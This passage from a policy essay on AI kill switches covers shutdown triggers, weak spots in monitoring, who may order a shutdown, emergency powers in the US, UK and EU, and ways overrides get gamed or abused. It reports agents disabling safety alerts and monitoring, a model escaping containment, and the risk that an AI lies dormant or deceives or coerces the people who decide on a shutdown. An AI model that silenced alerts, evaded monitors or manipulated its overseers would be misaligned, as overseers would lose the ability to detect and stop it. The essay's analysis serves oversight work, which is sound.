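The rule has had no clear public test. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. It isn't clear whether staff applied the 30-minute rule that day, but with a broken switch the rule would have failed however quickly they decided.

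Agents can also interfere with the alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) describes a case, disclosed in October, in which an agent disabled automatic alerts. Rao (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that the safeguards against AI are themselves vulnerable to it. The 30 minutes begin only when a person receives an alert, so they never begin if an agent silences it. Gruetzemacher's fail-safe principle suggests pausing the agents automatically whenever the monitoring system stops sending a regular "all clear".

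No trigger can respond to something the monitoring system misses. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The results come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a leading model, so they may be a poor guide to current monitoring.

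### Making shutdowns hurt less

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order a shutdown if they expect its harm to be manageable. He would prepare food supplies and backup power first, and he also mentions medicines. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

In the cloud provider example, suppose half of the 200,000 customers keep backups that cut their losses from $100 to $20. The containment cost falls from $20 million to $12 million, and the social threshold falls from 4% to 2.4%. With b at 1 and k at 0.1, the responder's threshold falls from 40% to 24%. The responder acts sooner, as Gruetzemacher predicts, but its threshold is still ten times the social one, so resilience limits the damage from the bias without correcting it.

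He offers no case in which such preparation changed a leader's decision. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises support him indirectly, because the players struggled with not knowing how much harm their measures would do. He also suggests that credible shutdown plans might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is more speculative, since the AI might wait until it was stronger.

Businesses can do some of this themselves. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises them to plan for a shutdown, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* recommends a second AI model that can take over immediately. A business's backup also makes it easier for responders to protect strangers, but nobody pays the business for that benefit. Businesses will therefore probably buy too few backups unless governments require or subsidise them.

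### Who should be able to order a shutdown?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which every obvious responder fails. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm doesn't know anything is wrong.

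Companies can usually act fastest, but they have the strongest commercial reasons to wait. A regulator loses no sales from a shutdown, but it would need technical staff who could judge the evidence within hours. Courts are more independent and can hear the other side, but hearings take time. An emergency order from the executive branch can reach many companies at once, but this power is the easiest to abuse.

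Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI. If companies refused to act, the realistic route would be the courts. Even a valid order might fail, because in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power. They argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

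Special chips might make such orders easier to enforce. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. Officials could then stop an agent by withholding authorisation, without cutting its power. But the chips would have to resist sophisticated tampering, and countries would have to agree to use them everywhere.

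It seems sensible to divide the power to order containment according to the damage a mistaken order could do. A company could freeze its own agents automatically, a regulator could order a freeze lasting a few days, and a court could decide whether to extend it. Only more drastic measures, such as closing a cloud region, would need an emergency order from the executive.

### Emergency powers by late 2026

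The US government has already forced a leading AI company to switch off its best models, although they had not gone rogue. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models shared them. It restored access to Fable 5 about two and a half weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

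The government issued the order quickly but with few visible safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The Harvard Law Review found that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. CEPA, a think tank, says the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems. If Anthropic's account is right, the order was an over-response.

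The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a more orderly power to respond to serious AI incidents. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts or shut down a model entirely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order proportionate action and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

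Some of the bill's triggers, such as ten deaths or $100 million of damage, come late. Others could come much earlier, such as an AI hiding its actions from a monitoring system or interfering with a shutdown. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to technology that a company makes available to others. It therefore might not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, an internal prototype that escaped during a test. The bill also gives officials no power over third-party servers that host copies of an AI.

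Members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected a last-resort shutdown power in September. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The proposal would have given operators notice and reasons before a shutdown (Okoone, *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*). That protects companies, but the notice could also warn the AI.

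Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a related power under the EU's AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is a product-safety power, and withdrawing a model from sale wouldn't stop copies that had already escaped.

| Power | Status | Who decides | How a company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control order | Used in June 2026, then lifted | US Commerce Department | Anthropic negotiated with the department |
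| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Petition within 48 hours, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| British amendment | Rejected by the government in September 2026 | The government | Challenge the order in the High Court |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts |

The American bill would give the department five days to answer a petition, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The order would have no expiry date. A fixed end date would be risky because an AI could lie dormant until then, but an order without one could leave customers cut off indefinitely. A law could instead require officials to show a judge every two weeks why the order was still necessary. If they failed, the system would restart in safe mode.

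### Gaming, abuse and override

Criminals or competitors might set off a trigger deliberately. If planting suspicious activity on 1,000 accounts made a provider suspend 200,000, an attacker could cause a large outage with little effort. A rogue AI could also produce false alarms until staff stopped believing them. Providers can make these attacks harder by requiring two independent signals and by containing less at a time. The software company Salesforce, for example, sells a switch that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios. Narrow measures leave an attacker less to gain, but they may miss agents that have spread.

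Anyone who stole control of a kill switch could cut off hospitals and power companies that relied on the model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would create the disaster that lawmakers want to prevent, though its title overstates the case. Requiring two people at separate organisations to approve the largest shutdowns would reduce the risk of such a theft, but would make those shutdowns somewhat slower.

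Political abuse is a more immediate worry. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic before the June order, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. An official with a grudge could describe an ordinary fault as a loss of control. Publishing the legal grounds for a shutdown and applying them to every company would make this harder. So would prompt court review, which need not delay the initial order.

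People may also abandon a rule when it starts to cause harm, as China's regulators did within days. They were probably right, because the rule was making the panic worse. OpenAI can rewrite its 30-minute rule at any time, and some flexibility is necessary in case a trigger would disconnect a hospital. A company could allow overrides but require a named person to sign a written reason. Any later disaster would then be much easier to trace to that person's decision, so they would be less willing to cancel a pause without good evidence.

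An override also gives a capable AI somebody to persuade. Colgan and colleagues warn that such an AI could deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The person who can cancel a pause should therefore have no contact with the AI and should check the evidence on a system the AI can't reach.
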